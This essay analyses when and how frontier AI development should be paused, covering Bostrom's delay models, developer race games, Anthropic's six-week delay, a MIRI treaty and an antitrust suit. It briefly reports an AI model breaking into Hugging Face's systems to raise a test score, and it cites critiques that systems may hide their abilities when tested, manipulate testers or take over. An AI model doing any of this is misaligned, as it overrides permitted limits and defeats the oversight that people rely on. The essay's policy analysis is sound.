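Slow safety progress again favors an early launch, and so does very fast progress, because the work is soon done. Delays are longest when progress is moderate, and discounting lengthens them. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the delay from 8 months to 2.6 years.

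At the 5 percent risk that critics often quote, Bostrom's simplest version favors an immediate launch unless safety work can cut the danger by more than about 37 percent a year. This result depends heavily on the person-affecting view. Suppose again that someone values humanity's survival as much as *F* extra years of life, and that only AI threatens humanity's survival. If safety work cuts the danger by 10 percent a year, this person should prefer at least some delay when *F* is above about 4,700 years, far below the 25,800 years needed to reject a launch forever. Someone may therefore care too little about posterity to rule out superintelligence but still enough to justify waiting for a safer version.

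### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A year of safety work may achieve more at some stages of AI development than at others. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

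In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25 percent a year for another year. Together, these two periods roughly halve the risk. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent a year after that. If AGI were available today and the slower schedule applied, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

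These figures mostly repeat Bostrom's assumptions about how long each stage lasts, because in each case people wait until progress slows down. The first burst ends after 0.3 years (3.6 months), the second after 1.3 years, and the five slower years end after 6.3 years. The qualitative idea is more useful, because a month of safety work probably achieves more when researchers can study the actual system.

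That idea is also the reason for his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20 percent, and safety work would remove 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If developers could build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, they would launch 3.7 years earlier than by default, at a risk of about 10 percent. In Bostrom's model, this is better than the slower route. But if they rushed and the pause then did not happen, they would launch at the full 20 percent, compared with 15.5 percent if they had taken the whole five years and not paused. Going fast at first therefore makes sense only for developers who can count on being able to stop.

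It also matters how close developers are to the stage at which Bostrom recommends slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, developers have already reached that stage.

He also argues for keeping the pause short because systems just below AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If they doubled everyone's yearly risk of death, the best pause for a 20 percent starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

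### From a launch date to a rule

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. The risk when AGI arrives could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Developers run a new test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone fails the test 30 percent of the time. After each result, developers revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

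The answer then becomes a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. In the scenario where AGI already exists and later safety progress is slowest, the best rule leads to an average wait of 1.7 years if the system's initial risk was really 5 percent, 4.9 years if it was 50 percent, and 8.6 years if it was 95 percent. Testing doesn't always make people more cautious. In one scenario, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk at launch, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Bostrom still counts this as an improvement because people get the benefits sooner.

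Tests like these easily expose a very dangerous system, but they are nearly useless for telling a tolerable risk from an intolerable one. A system with a 1 percent risk passes 99 percent of the time, and one with a 5 percent risk passes 95 percent. If developers thought both equally likely, and the risks stayed fixed, they would need 54 passes in a row to become 90 percent confident that they had the safer system. Much of the argument over the Russian roulette analogy concerns risks in this range.

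The model also assumes that the AI system doesn't try to influence the result. Häggström doubts this in his critique of the pre-release tests that AI companies run. A system that detects it is being tested can hide its abilities, so testers must trust the system before they can trust its results. He adds that no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and that companies have to run a system internally to test it. If it is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers are the first people it can manipulate. This last point also complicates the safety windfall, because the access that helps researchers study a powerful system gives that system its first chance to do harm.

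### How a pause could do harm

A pause might not help if it is carried out badly, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. If governments call a pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. An exemption for national security would push the work into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Rivals might also continue the work elsewhere. Enforcing a strict pause might require so much surveillance and control that societies drift towards totalitarianism.

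His most technical worry is an "overhang". If a pause stops companies from training new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, companies could jump straight to far more powerful systems when the pause ends. Society would have had no time to adjust to the systems in between, and the jump might be riskier than steady progress.

All of these could happen, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so a long list is little evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the dangers also exclude each other, since a pause can hardly be both an empty formality and the start of a police state. Bostrom also notes that campaigns for a pause might help even if they fail, for example by bringing in more money for safety research.

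He prefers a pause in which a company that is ahead of its competitors uses its lead to take extra precautions. This would require no new laws or inspectors, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He thinks any such lead is now only a few months, but in his model the first 3.6 months with the finished system lower the risk by 30 percent, so even a small lead might be worth using this way.

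### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists use the term *option value* for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value seems to favor caution here, because people who wait this year can still build superintelligence next year, whereas extinction ends every choice. If people were equally likely to err by waiting too long or by building too soon, waiting would be better because they could correct that mistake later.

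But waiting does not keep the choice open for everyone, because some people will die before a cure for aging arrives. A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares humanity to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water every time; the people in charge might postpone each launch date when it arrives. Even consistent people could do this. If decision-makers are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group will have reason to prefer a launch a few decades away.

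How much this matters again depends on what people value. Suppose a pause would remove a 5 percent risk entirely but might become permanent. Someone who cares only about their own life expectancy, and who accepts Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, would gain from the pause only if the chance of permanence is below about 5 percent, even ignoring deaths during the pause. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, and expects it to do so without superintelligence, can accept a much higher chance, because a permanent pause would forgo the benefits of superintelligence but preserve what they care about most.

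The option to stop later, which developers offer as a reassurance, protects people only if they would use it. A developer who accepted the 97 percent risk threshold from Bostrom's simplest model would launch even after discovering that the risk was 50 percent.

### What it takes to stop

A real option to stop requires a warning before it is too late, tests that people can trust to recognize the danger, and someone who is both able and willing to act. The earlier example shows how much this could achieve. In the dangerous world, where each release has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, let *w* be the chance that a release which doesn't kill everyone still gives a warning that makes developers stop for good. The total risk, counting the 90 percent chance that the world is safe, is

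0.1 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × (1 − *w*))

| Chance that each survived release leads to a stop | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent |
| 25 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 100 percent | 2 percent |

Even a perfect alarm leaves the 2 percent risk of the first release. An imperfect alarm still helps a lot, but only if a warning appears, people recognize it, and they then stop. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance of a stop is 51 percent and the total risk is 3.3 percent. If people stop after only 20 percent of the warnings they recognize, the total risk rises to 6.6 percent.

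Warnings have already made a developer stop. In the summer of 2026, an AI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This is encouraging, but the harm was visible and limited, and a model that patiently hid its intentions would give no such warning.

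A warning may also leave little time to stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Governments rarely act that quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

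A single company can stop its own work, but nobody can yet slow all the leading companies together. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His complaint is fair, because if a company decides for itself when to stop, outsiders can't know in advance what evidence would be enough.

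Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under that condition, a company could still train a system that has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, as long as it believed that safe AI was possible.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and stronger security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.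 The company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

This is evidence that a leading developer can slow down before a disaster. But outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

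The delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. If safety work lowered a 5 percent risk by a tenth each year, three more days would reduce it by less than 0.005 percentage points.

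That calculation probably understates the decision's benefit, because what researchers do with the time matters as well as how much they get. If the transferred employees raised the yearly rate of safety progress from 10 to 12 percent, a 5 percent risk would fall to 4.4 percent after a year instead of 4.5. That extra reduction is small, but it is more than twenty times the reduction from the three days.

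As an experiment, Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

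Gould and Bostock point out that this falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Even two years might not be enough, depending on the pace of safety work. If safety work cut the risk by 10 percent a year, a 5 percent risk would fall to about 4 percent in two years. If it cut the risk by 50 percent a year, the risk would fall to 1.25 percent. Lifland expects progress to be closer to the slower rate. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

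Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each would give humanity another 84 days. He thinks a driver who can't see the edge has to stop, whatever the other drivers do, and he complains that Amodei won't adopt longer waits without guarantees that Anthropic's competitors will do the same.

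## What does one developer's restraint achieve if rivals continue?

Developers usually respond to demands that they stop alone by saying that their rivals would carry on. In the analogy, several players are holding guns to the same heads, and a player who puts one gun down leaves the others loaded. How much one developer's restraint reduces the overall risk depends on how the risks from different developers are related.

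### Five revolvers

Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and each system has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6 percent

If one developer withdraws, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5 percent. That is still more than the risk of one pull in ordinary Russian roulette, so the objection is correct on that point. But the withdrawal removes 4.1 percentage points of risk, or about 326 million expected deaths. The risk from rivals only slightly reduces what a developer achieves by withdrawing. Even if the rivals together had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, another developer's independent 5 percent risk would add 2.5 points.

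The objection is stronger if the risks are not independent. Developers train their systems in similar ways, so perhaps all the systems would have the same fatal flaw or none would. Or perhaps only the first superintelligence matters, because it will either kill everyone or prevent anyone from building a dangerous one later. The table assumes that all the developers still in the race are equally likely to finish first.

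| Source of the danger | Risk with five developers | Risk after one withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Each system separately, 5 percent each | 22.6 percent | 18.5 percent |
| One flaw that all the systems share, 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| The first system only, 5 percent whoever builds it | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| The first system only, 3 percent from the developer who withdraws and 8 percent from the others | 7 percent | 8 percent |

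In the last row, withdrawing raises the risk because a less careful developer takes the lead. If the careful developer had a 50 percent chance of finishing first, its exit would raise the risk from 5.5 to 8 percent.

However, the last two rows depend on a successful superintelligence keeping everyone safe from later ones. If its owner can't or won't stop the other developers, each new system is another round of Russian roulette, and the calculation in the first row applies again. So a developer who wants to finish first for safety also needs a plan for controlling what everyone else builds afterwards, which many people would find alarming in itself.

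### A game for two developers

Rivals also affect what a developer stands to gain or lose. In a simple example, two developers can each race or stop. The outcome is worth 1 to each if both stop, and 0 if everyone dies. If both race and everyone survives, each gets 1.15. If only one races and everyone survives, the racer gets 1.3 and the other, who has fallen behind, gets 0.9. These values are invented, but they reflect the usual worry that stopping alone is worse than stopping together.

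Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the expected values:

| Extinction risk if both race, and if one does | Both stop | Both race | One races: value to the racer | One races: value to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 percent | 1 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 20 and 15 percent | 1 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| 40 and 30 percent | 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

At the lowest risks, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both prefer a race to a joint halt. So they would turn down even a perfectly enforceable agreement to stop.

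At 20 and 15 percent, each developer still does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 0.92 instead of the 1 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone won't solve it, because a developer who expects its rival to keep the promise gains by breaking its own.

At 40 and 30 percent, a developer no longer gains by racing against one that has stopped, since 0.91 is less than 1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if each trusts the other to stop. But if either expects the other to race, it will race too, because 0.69 is better than 0.63. With these values, a developer should stop if it thinks its rival has more than a 40 percent chance of stopping. Good information about the rival's intentions may be enough to sustain restraint here, without penalties.

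The objection about rivals matters most when the reward does not already justify the risk. With these payoffs, both developers prefer the race to a joint halt whenever the risk is below 13 percent. A developer who believes the risk is that low may be right that its rivals would continue, but it would build the system even if they stopped. An executive who says "I would stop if everyone else did" has conceded that the reward alone doesn't justify the risk.

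The result also depends on how much the developers value winning compared with surviving. If the gains and losses from the race were a tenth as large (1.015, 1.03 and 0.99 instead of 1.15, 1.3 and 0.9), even risks of 5 and 4 percent would make mutual restraint stable between developers who trusted each other. Developers who also valued everyone else's survival would be closer to this case, because a commercial lead is small compared with eight billion lives.

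In this game, a developer whose rival is racing should stop only if joining the race would cut the chance of survival by more than about 22 percent. If one racer creates a 30 percent risk, for example, two would have to create a risk of more than 45 percent for stopping to be the better choice. This is a calculation of self-interest, and a developer might have other reasons not to endanger people.

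### Racing to the precipice

The two-player game fixes the risks in advance, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) lets developers choose how much risk to take. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

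A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

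s × e/μ = 1/n, which means s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams mean less safety, because each team has less chance of winning and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

The danger is greater when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The strongest team then chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop enough precautions to overtake it. When the top two teams are almost equally capable, safety falls almost to zero.

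The table uses the report's formulas for the total risk of disaster and sets μ = 2, so the gap between the most and least able possible teams counts twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent |
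| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent | 19 percent | 44 percent |
| Everybody's | 42 percent | 67 percent | 23 percent | 45 percent |

The pattern has two exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability is safer than teams knowing only their own, though knowing no one's is still safest. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams but 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

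The model weakens the objection about rivals, because when one team withdraws, the others feel less pressure to skimp on safety. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent if no team knows any team's capabilities, and from 67 to 61 percent if every team knows them all.

But all the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk and the same prospects at the outset, so it can't represent the fear that the most careful team will leave the race. It also assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can be completely safe, so a team with no rivals would face no risk. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, having fewer competitors lowers the danger only if someone uses the extra time to find out how.

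### Staying in to change the race

Dario Amodei argues that a careful company can influence others by staying in the race. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He says such a company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, show the public detailed analyses of the risks, and attract talented people whom its competitors also want. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After hearing it a few times, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

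Amodei (2026) gives a second reason in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Unlike the first reason, this one requires Anthropic or another company in a democratic country to stay near the front.

He also concedes the main cost. The Race to the Top works better for a leading company, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". An example shows how large that cost could be before it outweighed the benefit. Suppose that only the first superintelligence matters and that rivals would build it with an 8 percent risk if a careful company stayed out. The careful company has a 30 percent chance of finishing first if it enters, and its own system would carry a 3 percent risk. If its entry raises the rivals' risk to *b*, staying in makes humanity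 safer only when

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × b < 8, which means b < 10.1 percent

If safety work normally lowers the rivals' risk by a tenth each year, a company's entry would do more harm than good once it brought the finish forward by more than about two and a quarter years. A company that also made its rivals more careful could speed up the race by more than that before doing more harm than good. Nobody has observed how the race would have gone without Anthropic, so neither Amodei nor his critics can estimate these numbers with much confidence.

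There is some evidence that one developer's example can influence others. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Amodei notes that a later White House accord on superintelligence called for similar steps across the industry. However, the government might have reached the idea without Anthropic, and its call for these steps doesn't mean other developers will adopt them.

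Any developer can also reason this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) notes that Elon Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. The paper describes developers who fear a catastrophe as stuck in a "collective action problem". If five developers each stay in the race because they consider themselves the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five keep racing while saying they would prefer a slower race. Each can argue that stopping is useless because the other four would continue.

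A developer who gives this excuse may still be right, since one of the five may really be safer. But outsiders have little reason to take a company's word for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the existing order would suit the leader, even if the leader's fears were genuine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but doesn't argue for it. If careful development is nearly as dangerous as careless development, replacing a careless leader with a careful one achieves little.

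### An agreement to stop together

If the leading developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they should welcome a rule that binds all of them. Stuart Russell says in Courthouse News that the chief executives want to disarm but feel unable to do so alone, which is consistent with this.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If safety work lowered a 5 percent risk by a tenth each year, six months would bring it down to 4.7 percent. That gain would disappear if the Chinese company was even slightly less careful, with a risk of 5.3 percent compared with the American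 leader's 5. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years.

They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if these didn't persuade them. The coalition would limit the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

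| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took roughly four and five times the upper limit on training compute, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

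Verification starts with hardware, since frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips that only a few suppliers can make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, while the coalition tracked new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors with physical access to the chips would check whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do part of this work.

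If each chip performs a quadrillion useful operations per second, 16 chips would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore slow a secret violation of the ban, but wouldn't by itself prevent people from training smaller models without permission.

Improvements in algorithms are harder to control than chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a training run at the treaty's upper limit would achieve what now takes nine times as many operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers with a new idea are much easier to hide than a building full of chips. Research restrictions would also require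 governments to police some scientific work. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course creates more.

Imperfect verification can still change a developer's incentives. In the earlier game with risks of 20 and 15 percent, a developer who secretly races gets 1.11 instead of 1. If inspectors who caught a cheat in time could end the danger and leave the cheat with 0.9, a detection rate of just over 50 percent would remove the incentive to cheat. That rate would protect everyone else much less, since nearly half of any attempts would succeed, and inspectors might discover others too late.

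Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also warn that delay makes it harder to enforce, because chips spread and AI takes over more of the research. They start from the premise that no benefit could justify a 10 percent chance of extinction. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent and expects great wealth or military power from AI has much less reason to sign.

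### Amodei's narrower plan

Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down together without stopping. In his first essay, he proposes three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. First, each company would embed outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

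Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. This avoids part of the objection about rivals, because a company gives up little of its lead by letting inspectors in, and their reports could help competitors trust it. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests, however, that evaluators might make rivals more reckless if they revealed how close a company was to success. Evidence about precautions would be safer to share than evidence about capabilities, though it may give away something about them too.

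In November, alongside Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It included required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules for the pace of frontier development. Unlike a voluntary promise, a law would bind every company in its territory, including those unwilling to cooperate.

Amodei's position on China differs sharply from MIRI's. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. Amodei wants to pursue cooperation with China while keeping export controls on chips, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An agreement would require both sides to fear the technology more than they fear each other. His approach may protect democracies if talks fail, but it also makes an agreement less attractive to China, which would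 have to slow down while accepting second place.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies that try to solve the collective action problem among themselves may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under that section in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the case, Buist v. Anthropic, is a proposed class action seeking triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

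The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favorable public replies from the other companies' leaders as acceptance, and cite no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would require a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver is evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

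These statements may not amount to an agreement. Several executives can publicly favor a slower pace without promising each other anything, and companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to release weaker products, which is different from working together on safety standards.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. If the plaintiffs win, developers could still stop alone, which they say is useless, but couldn't agree among themselves to stop together. A binding collective slowdown would then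 have to come through governments, as Russell had already argued on other grounds.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety. He is right to distrust rules that companies write for themselves. But the plaintiffs also argue that competition encourages responsibility. That is doubtful for this kind of risk, because customers can't leave a company after its product fails if the failure kills them all.

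American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a reason for restricting competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. That precedent gives AI companies a reason to want explicit permission to coordinate on safety, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the waiver debate makes the law seem more restrictive than it is. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several ways companies can already work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight.

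No news outlet had reported a ruling in the case by early December 2026. Until a court or the government clarifies the law, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against any joint commitment on the pace of development that is firm enough to change what its rivals do.

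## Does it matter that the people at risk have not agreed to it?

Even if every frontier AI developer agreed on a safe pace, the risk would still fall almost entirely on other people. Someone who plays Russian roulette alone risks only their own life, and a surgical patient signs a consent form before the operation, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people for their consent to AI development.

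The lack of consent matters even if the gamble is a good one. Suppose an operation has a 5 percent risk of death but would add ten years to a patient's life on average, and the patient understands this and refuses. A surgeon who operates anyway has done something seriously wrong, even if the patient wakes up healthy. Patients usually know better than surgeons how much they fear dying now and what they would do with the extra years. But even if this patient has misjudged the odds, the surgeon has no right to make the decision for them.

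A calculation of expected outcomes doesn't account for consent. It treats a 5 percent chance of death the same whether people take the risk voluntarily, accept it from others, or have it imposed on them against their will. Ethics has to distinguish these cases. It also has to distinguish acts whose moral difference probabilities alone don't obviously express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on risk, compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below.

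### Three separate complaints

People who object to the lack of consent may mean that no one was asked, that no one can opt out, or that the gains and losses fall on different people. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

A worldwide referendum, for example, would ask everyone, but the losing voters still couldn't opt out the way a patient can refuse surgery, because nobody can move away from a system that kills everyone. If 60 percent of the world's 8 billion people voted to build superintelligence at a 5 percent risk of extinction, the other 3.2 billion would face a risk they had not voted for, with 160 million expected deaths among them.

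The third complaint is that the risk is unfair, because extinction would kill everyone, including developers, but success could benefit developers' shareholders far more than most people. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the public is the most vulnerable. The study notes that this division between those responsible and those vulnerable is normal in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability protect the public. Comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing, and liability could never cover extinction because no one would survive to bring a claim.

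Any compensation would therefore have to be paid before the risk is taken. At $10 million per statistical life, compensation for a 5 percent risk of death comes to $500,000 per person, or $4 quadrillion for eight billion people. That is about a quarter of the $15 quadrillion of potential value that Stuart Russell has cited. The calculation is crude, since people want more per unit of risk when the risk is large, and $10 million is an American figure. It suggests that AI's potential value could in principle cover the compensation, but people who refused the money would still face the risk.

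### From a veto for everyone to a majority of the world

Häggström starts from the thought that it seems immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) explains that the idea began in medicine as a way to protect patients' autonomy, and that people later proposed it as a way to justify technological risks.

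Häggström then asks whether consent can work for a project that affects everyone. He thinks the closest analogy in the literature may be geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. *Consenting to Geoengineering* quotes the Oxford Principles, a proposed set of rules. Under these rules, researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people.

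Informed consent includes a right to refuse, which creates a difficulty that Häggström takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead. Even if each person had only a one in a billion chance of objecting, the chance that none of eight billion people would object would be about 0.03 percent. But if people have no veto, some will bear a risk they have not agreed to. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

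Häggström concludes that the medical concept of consent doesn't fit, but he doesn't think this leaves companies free to do as they like. He asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he wrote that "we have none of this". He bases his demand both on the risk of extinction and on the disruption he expects even from successful AI, which he thinks will cause havoc in every part of the labor market and transform society.

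In 2026 he went further and said it was reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". Häggström also accused Nick Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for saying nothing about consent in a paper on when to launch superintelligence.

National elections could not meet this standard. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American vote would leave out nearly everyone at risk. Children, who have the most years to lose, are about 30 percent of the world's population. Unless adults voted on their behalf, more than 70 percent of adults would have to agree to form a majority of everyone alive.

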